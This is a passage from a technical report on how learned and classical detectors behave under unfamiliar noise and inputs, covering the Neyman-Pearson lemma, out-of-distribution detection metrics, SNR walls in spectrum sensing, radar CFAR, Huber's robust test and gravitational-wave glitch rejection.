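# How learned detectors behave on inputs they were never trained to reject

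## Signal detection and what it assumes about noise

A detector takes an input and decides whether some particular thing is present: an aircraft in a radar echo, a tumour in a scan, an attack in a network log. A learned detector gets its decision rule by fitting a model to data. Designers tune a detector's rule on the background they know and measure its error rates on more of the same background. In use, the detector also receives inputs unlike that background, such as a new kind of interference, an object absent from the training set, or an attack written after the rule was tuned. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and statisticians worked out by the mid-1950s, exactly describes detection against the background the rule was tuned for. Its assumptions also show where detectors start to go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

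### The score, the threshold and the two errors

Signal detection theory assumes that an input contains either noise alone or noise plus a signal. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps and sees what may be an outline. The theory reduces all the evidence to one number, the score, which tends to be higher when a person is approaching but varies randomly in both cases. A detector raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

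A detector can make two kinds of error. It can produce a false alarm (false positive), where it raises an alarm with no signal present, or a miss (false negative), where it raises no alarm although a signal is present. "Positive" always means "alarm" here, but much of the machine-learning literature reverses this convention.

Suppose that noise alone gives normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a signal shifts the mean to 3 without changing the standard deviation. If the designer accepts false alarms on 1% of noise-only inputs, the threshold should be 2.33, because 1% of noise scores lie above it. The detector then catches 75% of signals. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 would catch 91% of signals but raise the false alarm rate to 5%.

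The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the share of signals caught against the share of noise that triggers false alarms, for every possible threshold. It starts at (0,0), where the detector never fires, and ends at (1,1), where it always does. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them. The area under the curve, AUROC or AUC, equals the probability that a random signal scores higher than a random piece of noise. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and the example comes to 0.98. In anomaly detection, anomalies (inputs that do not come from the source of normal data, also called outliers) take the place of signals.

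No point on the curve is right for every purpose. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), compared the choice to a court's: is it worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one? They left that to the investigator. If someone can put prices on the errors, a rule follows, which Landy derives. Raise the alarm when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{signal})}{p(x \mid \text{noise})} > \frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{signal})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

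where x is the observation. An airport baggage screener gets contradictory advice from the right-hand side. Bombs are very rare, which pushes the threshold up, and missing one is a catastrophe, which pushes it down.

### The likelihood-ratio test and the matched filter

The left-hand side of that rule is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a signal is present divided by its probability under noise alone. Neyman and Pearson proved that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that fires when this ratio exceeds a constant has the fewest misses, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

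The proof compares the likelihood-ratio test with any rival test that has the same false-alarm rate. Let W be the set of inputs on which the likelihood-ratio test fires, and let V be the set on which the rival fires. Inputs in both sets contribute equally to both tests' rates, so the tests can differ only on inputs in W alone or V alone. These two leftover parts have equal probability under noise because the false-alarm rates are equal. Since W contains exactly the inputs whose likelihood ratio is above the test's threshold, its leftover part has at least as much probability under the signal as V's. The rival therefore detects no more signals than the likelihood-ratio test.

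The likelihood ratio depends on both densities, so the designer has to know both. With N(0,1) for noise and N(3,1) for signal, the ratio is exp(3x − 4.5). This rises with x, so a plain threshold on x is the best possible test.

Real measurements usually consist of many samples over time. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Signal Detection*, their lecture notes, treat a receiver that records r[1], …, r[L] and looks for a pulse of known shape s[1], …, s[L]. The noise is white and Gaussian: each sample's noise is independent of the others and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

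$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_n r[n]\,s[n] - \frac{1}{2}\sum_n s[n]^2\right)$$

Only the first sum depends on the recording, so the best detector multiplies the recording by the expected pulse, sample by sample, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Engineers call this a matched filter. Its performance depends only on the energy of the pulse (the sum of its squared samples) divided by the noise variance. If this ratio is 9, the total, suitably rescaled, follows N(0,1) without the pulse and N(3,1) with it, as in the example above. Oppenheim and Verghese simulated sending 10,000 bits as positive or negative pulses through heavy noise, and the matched filter cut the error rate from 46% to 25%.

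If the noise is white but not Gaussian, the matched filter still gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio of any linear filter, but in general it no longer makes the fewest errors.

### Getting the noise slightly wrong

If the noise is Gaussian but has a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of the 1 the designer assumed, the threshold of 2.33 is only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean. False alarms rise from 1% to about 3.7%, and the share of signals caught falls from 75% to 70%. Restoring the 1% false-alarm rate would require a threshold of 3.02, and the detector would then catch only 49% of signals.

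Misjudging the noise raises the false alarm rate by a larger factor when the target rate is lower. For a target of one false alarm in 100,000, the threshold is 4.26, and the same misjudged noise produces about 52 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the target. Rates that low depend entirely on the far tail of the distribution, where a designer has the least data.

AUROC only falls from 0.98 to 0.95 here, because it measures how well the scores rank signals above noise, regardless of the threshold. A detector can keep a high AUROC while its alarms become useless. Benchmarks such as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compares methods for detecting unfamiliar images, therefore also report an error rate at one fixed threshold.

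### An anomaly from another direction

Getting the strength of the signal wrong does much less harm than getting the noise wrong. If the signal had been N(5,1), the best test at a 1% false-alarm rate would still have been a threshold of 2.33 on the same score. Neyman and Pearson noted that one test is best for every alternative with a mean above the noise mean and a different test is best for every alternative with a mean below it, so no single test is best for both.

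With two measurements per input, a detector can be wrong in many more directions. Suppose normal data follow N(0,I), so the two coordinates are independent and each follows N(0,1). The designer knows one kind of anomaly, which has the same distribution but is centred at (3,0). The likelihood ratio between the two depends only on the first coordinate, since the second has the same distribution in both. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best test flags an input when its first coordinate exceeds 1.64, and it catches 91% of the known anomalies.

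A new kind of anomaly centred at (0,3) is exactly as far from normal data as the old kind. But its first coordinate follows N(0,1), just as it does for normal data, so the detector catches only 5% of these anomalies, the same as its false-alarm rate. Its AUROC on them is 0.5. The detector flags anomalies centred at (−3,0) even less often than it flags normal data.

A designer who doesn't know where anomalies will appear might measure distance from the origin instead. A threshold at 2.45 flags 5% of normal data and catches about 77% of anomalies at distance 3, whatever their direction.

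| Detector, at 5% false alarms | Caught, centre (3,0) | Caught, centre (0,3) | Caught, centre (−3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate above 1.64 | 91% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| Distance from origin above 2.45 | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The table is consistent with the lemma. The first detector is optimal for the anomaly at (3,0) because it ignores every direction that does not help detect that anomaly, which also leaves it barely able to detect the one at (0,3). Neyman and Pearson drew much the same picture in 1933, with one cluster of points for the hypothesis under test and one for each of two rival hypotheses. They observed that the best region for rejecting the tested hypothesis in favour of one rival was not the best for the other. Where no common best region exists, they proposed a compromise region that includes part of each.

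The distance detector also makes an assumption about anomalies, though a vaguer one. Neyman and Pearson showed that distance from the centre is the best score if the alternative has the same centre as the noise and a larger spread. Many detectors flag an input when its probability density under normal data is low. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) treats this as a likelihood-ratio test that assumes the unknown distribution of outliers has equal density everywhere. If the normal data form a round cloud, the low-density points are those far from the centre, so the distance detector is the best test against outliers that are equally likely to be anywhere.

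The distance detector responds to shifts in every direction, so it becomes less sensitive as the number of measurements grows. With the anomaly still at distance 3 and the false-alarm rate at 5%, it detects about 49% of anomalies when each input has 10 independent coordinates. With 100 coordinates it detects about 16%, because random variation in the 99 irrelevant coordinates hides the shift in the relevant one. The filter for the known direction detects 91% in both cases. An image has thousands of coordinates, so a usable detector of unfamiliar images has to favor some directions over others, based on a guess, made by a designer or resulting from training, about which ones matter.

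### What the theory takes as given

The guarantees behind these calculations rest on four conditions.

1. The designer knows the noise distribution, including its spread and its tails. Radio receivers, for one, know their noise power only approximately.
2. The designer knows the alternative. *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) points out that the lemma does not extend to hypotheses with unknown parameters, because the best test would in general depend on their values. Outliers are a worse case, since nobody can even list the parameters. Zhang and Wischik argue that methods for finding them work with a stand-in for the missing distribution, whether a flat density, a collection of other images or a measure of image complexity. How well a given stand-in carries over to other outliers they leave as an open question.
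3. The distributions stay the same between tuning and use, a property called stationarity. In practice designers often set the threshold on a calibration set, normal data that they held back from training. The resulting false-alarm rate carries over only if later normal data come from the same source. Neyman and Pearson themselves presented a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps errors rare in the long run, with no claim about any single case.
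4. The base rate, the share of inputs that really contain the signal, stays fixed. The lemma needs no base rate, but anyone who must act on an alarm does.

The last condition deserves some arithmetic. Let π be the base rate, D the share of signals that the detector catches and F its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two attacks a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of 2 attack records in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms are true. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are true, and Axelsson expected that everyone would then ignore the alarms.

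When the signal is this rare, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, so a small error in the assumed noise can change that share greatly. If Axelsson's detector had a Gaussian score and the noise were 30% wider than assumed, the fiftyfold rise in false alarms would lower the share from 66% to about 4%, even if the detector still caught every attack. If attacks instead became ten times rarer, with the detector and the noise unchanged, the share would fall from 66% to about 17%.

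### Two roles for a new input

Whether an unforeseen input produces a false alarm or a miss depends on what the detector is for.

Some detectors search for a known signal. A radio receiver is designed to detect a particular kind of transmission, and a gravitational-wave observatory compares its data with waveforms computed in advance. These searches treat anything unforeseen as noise. If an unforeseen input resembles the signal closely enough to cross the threshold, it causes a false alarm. An input that resembles the target without being one is called a confounder. For example, brief instrument faults are confounders in gravitational-wave searches.

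Other detectors look for bad inputs, such as malicious software, network attacks or forbidden requests to a chatbot. For these detectors, an unforeseen input is often one they should stop. If it looks unlike the bad examples the designers had, its score stays low and the detector misses it.

The ranking of the two detectors in the plane reverses between these uses. Suppose that the cloud at (3,0) is a wanted signal and the cloud at (0,3) is a new kind of interference. The one-coordinate filter now does very well, since the interference sets it off 5% of the time, no more often than ordinary noise. The distance detector gives false alarms on 77% of the interference. Ignoring unfamiliar directions therefore helps when detecting a known signal, though it is a fault when looking for unknown threats. It helps less if the interference is close to the signal. Interference centred at (2,0), for example,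 would set off the filter 64% of the time.

Detectors of bad inputs can both miss more of them and raise more false alarms, because harmless inputs change as well. Axelsson reviewed an evaluation of intrusion detectors conducted for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The detectors relied on signatures, which are prewritten descriptions of known attacks. Their detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack. Their false-alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected that this was an artefact of the test, because the attacks varied between the training and test data while the harmless background traffic did not. Axelsson could not check this because US export restrictions prevented access to the data. If so, the evaluation tested for misses on new attacks but hardly tested for false alarms on new harmless traffic.

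### Kinds of shift and a misleading abbreviation

Machine-learning researchers call data in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Any change between the data a detector was tuned on and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides such changes into two kinds. Under covariate shift, familiar things look different, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the rule that links inputs to their correct labels, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the inputs include kinds of thing that were not in the training data, so the distribution of labels, P(Y), changes as well. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that encounters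 its first bicycle, which is a semantic shift, and one that has to work at night, which is a covariate shift.

Most detectors of unfamiliar images should flag a new class, such as a bicycle, but accept a familiar class photographed in darkness. The two cases are hard to separate in practice. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, a change in appearance rather than class, and so easily mistook altered images of familiar classes for outliers. These normally count as false alarms, but Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging, where the designers may want a model to refuse any picture that differs from its training data, for whatever reason.

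Papers in this field often report "FPR@95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but its meaning depends on which class is counted as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal images as positive, so a "false positive" is an outlier that the system accepts as normal, which this report calls a miss. The threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so the figure is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) counts outliers as positive, so its figure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

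The two quantities differ even for the same detector. The distance detector in the plane misses 23% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate, and its false alarm rate is 28% when it catches 95% of them. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation, so readers comparing figures have to check which class counts as positive in each paper.

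## Radio receivers that do not know their noise level exactly

Licence holders use much of the radio spectrum only in some places or at some times, so engineers have designed devices that transmit in a licensed band while the licence holder is silent. Such a device has to detect whether a licensed transmitter is on. A false alarm leaves a free channel unused, and a miss can disrupt somebody's television reception. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) showed that a small uncertainty about the noise power can make it impossible to detect a weak signal reliably, however long the device listens.

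The signals are very weak. Engineers express the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal power divided by noise power, in decibels, where 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 1 dB is a factor of about 1.26. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IEEE 802.22 standard for devices in vacant television channels requires reliable detection at −22 dB, where the signal has 0.6% of the power of the noise. One reason is the hidden terminal problem, in which a device behind a hill may barely receive a television transmitter and still interfere with a house that receives it well.

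### Why longer listening helps

The simplest method is the energy detector, which averages the received power and reports a signal if the average exceeds a threshold. It needs no information about the signal's form. Let σ² be the noise power, P the signal power and N the number of independent samples, of which a receiver gets about one per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Without a signal, the average varies around σ² with a standard deviation of σ²/√N. A signal moves the centre to σ² + P. Listening longer reduces the random variation but leaves the gap of P unchanged, so a receiver that knows the noise power exactly can eventually detect any signal, however weak, although a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many samples.

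At −22 dB, the detector needs about 550,000 samples to keep false alarms and misses to 1% each. It can collect these from a 6 MHz television channel in a tenth of a second. The standard allows up to 2 seconds (Kim and Shin, *In-band Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks*), so listening time does not limit detection.

### The wall

Now suppose the designer knows the noise power only to within a factor ρ either way, so that it lies somewhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ². With unlimited listening, the average power settles on its true value. If the channel is empty, this can be anything up to ρσ². If a signal is present, it can be anything from σ²/ρ + P upwards. The two ranges overlap unless

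$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\rho} + P > \rho\sigma^2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{P}{\sigma^2} > \rho - \frac{1}{\rho} = \frac{\rho^2-1}{\rho}$$

The right-hand side is the SNR wall. Below it, a signal in quiet noise can have the same average power as slightly louder noise alone, so no threshold separates the two. In the formal definition that Bollig and colleagues use, a detector is below its wall if no observation time, however long, can guarantee that both error rates are under one half.

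The wall is at −3.3 dB when the noise power is uncertain by 1 dB, and at about −13.4 dB when it is uncertain by 0.1 dB. To reach −22 dB, the designer would have to know the noise power to within about 0.014 dB, or 0.3%. Thermal noise power is proportional to absolute temperature, so warming a receiver by one degree near room temperature is enough to raise the noise power by that much.

The number of samples needed also rises steeply just above the wall. The table gives approximate numbers for 1% false alarms and 1% misses.

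| SNR | Noise power known exactly | Known to ±0.1 dB | Known to ±1 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 dB | 130 | 150 | 24,000 |
| −10 dB | 2,400 | 8,200 | impossible |
| −13 dB | 9,000 | 1.4 million | impossible |
| −22 dB | 550,000 | impossible | impossible |

If a designer ignores uncertainty in the noise level, listening longer makes false alarms more frequent. Suppose the threshold gives 1% false alarms at the assumed noise power, but the real noise is 0.1 dB (2.3%) louder. With 2,400 samples, the false-alarm rate rises to 12%. With 550,000 samples, the detector fires practically every time, because the average is precise enough to show the extra noise power.

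A cautious designer sets the threshold for the highest noise level that could occur. This keeps false alarms under control, so the whole performance loss from noise uncertainty takes the form of missed signals. In *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010), an energy detector with a noise uncertainty of 0.33 dB detected the signal 28% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the noise power was known but a different hardware fault was present, it detected the signal more than 99.9% of the time.

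The problem arises again in plans for 6G mobile networks, whose base stations may have to share frequencies with satellites. In *Data-Driven Spectrum Access Technologies for 6G*, Sohrabi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) derive a minimum SNR of ρ² − 1 for an energy detector at a base station. This is the same wall, expressed relative to the lowest possible noise power instead of the nominal one. Using several receivers together does not remove the wall either. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives one wall for receivers that combine their measurements and another for receivers that combine their decisions.

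### What knowledge of the signal buys

Tandra and Sahai found that if the form of the signal is unknown, even the best detector does little better than the energy detector, which uses only the average power of a recording.

Adding a signal made of random positive and negative pulses to Gaussian noise changes the shape of the distribution as well as its width, but the change in shape is proportional to the square of the SNR. Excess kurtosis, a measure of the weight of the tails, is 0 for a Gaussian, and at −22 dB the signal changes it to about −0.00008. To use this change in shape, the designer would have to know that the noise is Gaussian to the same precision.

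Knowing the signal helps far more, because the receiver can then use a matched filter, which needs only about 1,700 samples at −22 dB for the same error rates. By the formula of Sohrabi and colleagues, an uncertainty of 1 dB raises this to about 2,200. Their matched filter has no wall, but they assume the receiver has an exact copy of the incoming signal for as long as it listens, an assumption they call unrealistic.

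Real channels change as people, vehicles and the receiver itself move. Tandra and Sahai accounted for this by assuming that the channel stays stable only for blocks of $N_c$ samples. Within a block, the matched filter adds the signal in step and so raises its power relative to the noise by a factor of $N_c$. Between blocks the phase shifts unpredictably, so the receiver can only add up the energies of the filter's outputs. That makes it an energy detector again, with a wall $N_c$ times lower:

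$$\frac{1}{N_c}\cdot\frac{\rho^2-1}{\rho}$$

With a noise uncertainty of 1 dB and blocks of 100 samples, the wall falls from −3.3 to −23.3 dB, just enough for the television standard. This assumes that the receiver knows the whole signal in advance. Many transmissions instead combine unpredictable data with a pilot, a small fixed component that receivers use for synchronisation. If the pilot has a tenth of the signal's power, the wall rises to −13.3 dB.

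Feature detectors need less information than the matched filter. They look for a regularity in the transmission, such as the steady rate at which it sends symbols, without knowing the symbols. Their wall is inversely proportional to the square root of the stable time, so making the blocks a hundred times longer lowers it by only 10 dB, compared with 20 dB for the matched filter. This is because the strength of such a regularity is already proportional to the signal's power, P. Combining blocks squares it again, so the detector compares P² with an uncertain noise term of about σ⁴/$N_c$.

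A detector can also use a score that does not depend on the noise power. The maximum-minimum-eigenvalue detector calculates the covariance matrix of samples from different moments or antennas, then divides the largest eigenvalue by the smallest. When only noise is present, doubling its power doubles both eigenvalues and leaves the ratio unchanged. White noise is uncorrelated between samples, so the ratio approaches 1 as the receiver listens longer. A signal correlates the samples and makes the ratio larger.

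This detector seemed free of the problem until Bollig and colleagues proved that it also has a wall, caused by uncertainty about how correlated the noise is. If two noise samples have correlation r, noise alone gives a ratio of at least (1 + r)/(1 − r). In the simplest case, two samples contain the same piece of signal at an SNR of s, and their ratio in white noise is 1 + 2s. Noise with correlation s/(1 + s) produces exactly the same ratio without any signal. At −22 dB, a correlation of 0.006 is enough to imitate the signal. Bollig and colleagues list sources of correlated noise that include imperfect receiver filters, radio noise from the galaxy, and bursts from electrical machinery that last for several samples.

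### Estimating the noise from neighbouring cells

Radar engineers also face an unknown background and usually estimate it from the data around each measurement. A radar sorts its echoes into cells by distance, and often by speed. The background in a cell includes receiver noise and clutter, meaning echoes from sources such as rain, land or waves. Cell-averaging constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection compares the power in the tested cell with a multiple, a, of the average power in M nearby training cells. It skips the cells right beside the tested one, called guard cells, because the target's echo may have spread into them.

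If the power in every cell follows an exponential distribution with the same unknown mean, the chance of a false alarm is

$$P_{FA} = \left(1+\frac{a}{M}\right)^{-M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = M\left(P_{FA}^{-1/M}-1\right)$$

The unknown mean cancels out of the false alarm probability. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) defines the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) property as the designer's ability to set the multiplier without knowing the clutter power. Having to estimate the mean raises the threshold only slightly if there are plenty of training cells. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) used 56 of them. For one false alarm in a million, 56 cells require a multiplier of 15.7, compared with 13.8 when the mean is known exactly, so the threshold is about 0.6 dB higher.

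The method assumes that the training cells have the same background as the tested cell, which is not true at the edge of a patch of clutter. If the tested cell is just inside a rain shower whose echoes are ten times as strong as the background outside, and half of the 56 training cells lie outside, the same calculation gives about 460 false alarms per million instead of one. If the tested cell is just outside the shower and half of the training cells are inside, the threshold is on average 5.5 times too high and the radar can miss weak targets. A second target among the training cells also raises the threshold.

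Engineers have developed variants for each of these problems. Greatest-of CFAR averages the cells on each side separately and uses the larger average. It handles clutter edges better, but *A Low-Complexity Radar Detector Outperforming OS-CFAR for Indoor Drone Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) notes that it detects fewer targets when several are close together. Smallest-of CFAR uses the smaller average and has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Order-statistic CFAR sorts the training cells by power and uses the value at a set rank, for example three-quarters of the way up, so a few strong echoes have little effect. It works well when targets are close together, but *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) reports that it also degrades where the clutter changes. A designer choosing among these variants has to guess whether the training cells are more likely to contain an edge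 or another target.

More elaborate estimates of the clutter have the same weakness. *Robust Burg Estimation of Radar Scatter Matrix for Autoregressive structured SIRV* (2016) tested detectors that estimate correlations in the clutter as well as its power. Contaminated training cells prevented the detectors from keeping a constant false-alarm rate, especially when the estimators gave unusual cells full weight.

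### Calibrating on site

A television broadcast fills its whole channel, and the next channel may carry another station, so a device in the television bands lacks the target-free neighbouring cells that a radar usually has. Tandra and Sahai proposed a matched filter that calibrates the noise while the receiver is running. For example, if the signal contains a pilot tone, the receiver can compare the power at the tone's frequency with the power just beside it. A temperature change that raises both equally then does not affect the comparison.

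The comparison requires the noise to be equally strong at both frequencies. If the designer knows the ratio between them only to within a factor ρ′, the detector can mistake ordinary noise for a tone, and the wall is the same as before with ρ′ in place of ρ. This may still be a large improvement, since noise should differ less between two adjacent frequencies than between two different days. *Sensitive White Space Detection with Spectral Covariance Sensing* (2009) considers the matched filter generally impractical because it needs perfect synchronisation with the signal.

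Sohrabi and colleagues suggest that every cell of a mobile network stop transmitting in some time slots and frequencies, which would be reserved for sensing. This would remove the network's own signals, which are a large and rapidly changing part of the background. The base stations would have to be synchronised to within a few microseconds. The designer would still have to bound the power of the remaining receiver noise and outside interference.

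Hammouda and Wallace (2012) replace the bound with a probability distribution for the noise level, so the designer can apply the likelihood-ratio test to the combined model. They describe this as avoiding the wall. The detector does always perform better than chance, but the improvement can be slight. Suppose the noise level varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.1 dB and stays constant at each site. A signal at −22 dB raises the total power by only 0.027 dB. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the energy detector then catches only about 2% of signals, even with an endless recording. The false-alarm rate is also an average over sites, so it can be higher at an unusually noisy site.

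### Huber's test for the worst case

The wall is one case of a more general limit. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) replaced the exact noise and signal distributions with neighbourhoods of similar distributions, then looked for the minimax test, which is the one that performs best in the worst case.

In the best-known version, each sample follows the designer's model with probability 1 − ε and comes from any other distribution with probability ε. The designer sets ε to the largest share of bad samples that the test has to tolerate. The solution is the likelihood-ratio test for the least favourable pair, which is the noise distribution and signal distribution in the two neighbourhoods that are hardest to tell apart. Huber showed that this test amounts to using the ordinary likelihood ratio with upper and lower limits on each sample's contribution.

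In the earlier example, with N(0,1) for noise and N(3,1) for a signal, each sample x adds 3x − 4.5 to the log-likelihood ratio, which is −4.5 for a typical noise sample (x = 0). A burst of interference at x = 20 adds 55.5, enough to offset twelve typical noise samples. If each sample could add at most 4.5, the burst would offset only one.

Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, point out that the most harmful outliers lie in the same range as clean data and resemble samples from the opposite hypothesis. Limiting extreme values therefore doesn't deal with them, and the data can look clean while the detector fails.

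If the contamination fraction ε is large enough, the two neighbourhoods overlap, so a single distribution belongs to both. The least favourable likelihood ratio is then constant, and the test is no better than guessing. In an example from Fauß and colleagues, with one Gaussian centred at −2 and a wider one centred at 0, the overlap begins at about 28% contamination. The same overlap occurs at the SNR wall, where the neighbourhoods consist of possible noise powers instead of possible contaminations.

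Detectors can tolerate far fewer arbitrary samples when the signal is weak. Suppose the noise in each sample follows N(0,1) and a radio signal at −22 dB also looks like Gaussian noise. The signal then changes only the variance, from 1 to 1.006, and the neighbourhoods overlap once about 0.15% of samples can be arbitrary. If the signal is instead a known constant with the same power, the figure is about 3%, so knowing the signal increases the tolerance here too.

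*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends Huber's approach to hypotheses that are each a family of distributions, and to tests that can stop at any time. Its guarantee also holds when a stated share ε of the data is corrupted.

Fauß and colleagues recommend estimating the unknown quantities where this is reliable, and using a minimax test where the environment changes too fast or the whole shape of a distribution is in doubt. They defend the loss of peak performance with the example of a smoke detector, whose sensitivity in the laboratory matters little if it has to work for years in a dusty basement. They also warn against making the neighbourhood too large, because the test then performs poorly under ordinary conditions. If the neighbourhood is too small, the real noise may lie outside it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

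## Gravitational-wave searches and unmodelled noise

Huber's test needs a bound on how far the noise departs from the model. Nobody can set a useful bound for gravitational-wave observatories, because their recordings are full of short disturbances of many shapes, often of unknown cause. Yet physicists searching these recordings report false-alarm rates below one per 100,000 years. They can reject most disturbances because they know the signal in great detail. They then use the recordings, without a model of the noise, to measure how often the remaining disturbances cause false alarms.

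Two black holes or neutron stars orbiting each other lose energy to gravitational waves, spiral inwards and merge. A passing wave changes the lengths of an observatory's two perpendicular arms by slightly different amounts, and the observatory records the difference as a fraction of the arm length. LIGO has two observatories in the United States, at Hanford (Washington) and Livingston (Louisiana), and a third observatory, Virgo, is in Italy.

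### The filter bank and its response to glitches

General relativity predicts the gravitational wave from a merger, given the masses and spins of the two objects. The wave is a chirp, which rises in frequency and strength until the objects merge. The masses and spins are unknown beforehand, so the search runs a separate matched filter for each of many combinations. *GW150914* (2016), the LIGO and Virgo collaborations' paper on the search that found the first signal, describes a bank of about 250,000 predicted waveforms, or templates, for pairs of up to 100 solar masses in total. The templates are so closely spaced that fewer than 1% of simulated signals lost more than 3% of their signal-to-noise ratio because no template matched them exactly.

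An observatory's noise is stronger at some frequencies than at others, so the filter divides each frequency's contribution by the noise power there, $S_n(f)$. For a recording s and a template h, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{|\langle s|h\rangle|}{\sqrt{\langle h|h\rangle}}, \qquad \langle s|h\rangle = 4\int_0^\infty \frac{\tilde s(f)\,\tilde h^*(f)}{S_n(f)}\,df$$

where the tilde marks a Fourier transform. The search slides each template along the recording and notes a trigger wherever ρ peaks above 5.5.

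In steady Gaussian noise, ρ exceeds a value x with probability exp(−x²/2), which is about 2 in 10²² for x = 10. Even with 4,096 samples a second and 250,000 templates, Gaussian noise would push ρ above 10 less than once in 100,000 years.

Real recordings reach far higher values because of glitches, short disturbances from the instrument or its surroundings. Usman, Nitz and colleagues (2015), in *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, show a glitch with a ρ of about 1,000 that looked nothing like a merger. A matched filter's output is a sum of products, so a large enough spike gives a large total whatever its shape. The filter also responds for as long as any part of it overlaps the spike, and in this example it produced triggers with ρ around 10 for up to eight seconds on either side.

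A glitch can also hide a real signal. In August 2017 LIGO recorded GW170817, the first signal from merging neutron stars and the loudest gravitational-wave signal up to then. *GW170817* (Abbott et al., 2017) reports that the signal lasted about 100 seconds and that, 1.1 seconds before the merger, a glitch of under 5 milliseconds saturated part of the control system at Livingston. Similar glitches occurred every few hours at each site, and their cause was unknown. The glitch kept the online search from registering the signal at Livingston, although it was stronger there than at Hanford (a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 against 18.8).

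Researchers who looked at plots of the data saw the chirp clearly at both sites. They set the data around the glitch to zero and ran the search again, which confirmed the signal. Astronomers needed a map of its sky position to point their telescopes, and *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) reports a delay of 5 hours and 14 minutes before they had one. By LIGO's fourth observing run, software could cut out such glitches automatically and produce a map within seconds.

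Cutting out data also removes part of the signal, so for the final measurements the collaborations modelled the glitch and subtracted it. This method treats whatever appears consistently at both sites as signal and whatever appears at only one as glitch. Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues tested it in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817* (2018) by adding simulated signals to recordings with similar glitches, and recovered the masses and spins without bias.

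### Telling glitches from mergers

A gravitational wave reaches both LIGO sites, while most glitches affect only one. The search therefore keeps a trigger only if the same template also responds at the other site within 15 milliseconds. A wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, and the other 5 allow for timing errors. If glitches like the one in GW170817 occur independently every three hours at each site, two will fall within 15 milliseconds only about once in 120 years. But a loud glitch that sets off triggers for 16 seconds has many more chances to coincide with something at the other site, so this test alone is not enough.

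The next defence checks whether the power in a trigger has the right distribution over frequency. The physicist Bruce Allen developed this chi-squared test. It splits the template into p frequency bands, chosen so that a real signal contributes equally to each. Let $z_i$ be the filter output from band i, as a complex number, and let z be their sum, so that ρ = |z|. The test statistic is

$$\chi_r^2 = \frac{p}{2p-2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\left|z_i-\frac{z}{p}\right|^2$$

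This is close to 1 for a real signal in Gaussian noise, however strong the signal, because every band then supplies its expected share and only the noise contributes to the sum. The search uses the result to reduce the score of suspicious triggers:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\rho}{\left[\left(1+(\chi_r^2)^3\right)/2\right]^{1/6}} \quad \text{if } \chi_r^2 > 1, \qquad \hat\rho = \rho \ \text{ otherwise}$$

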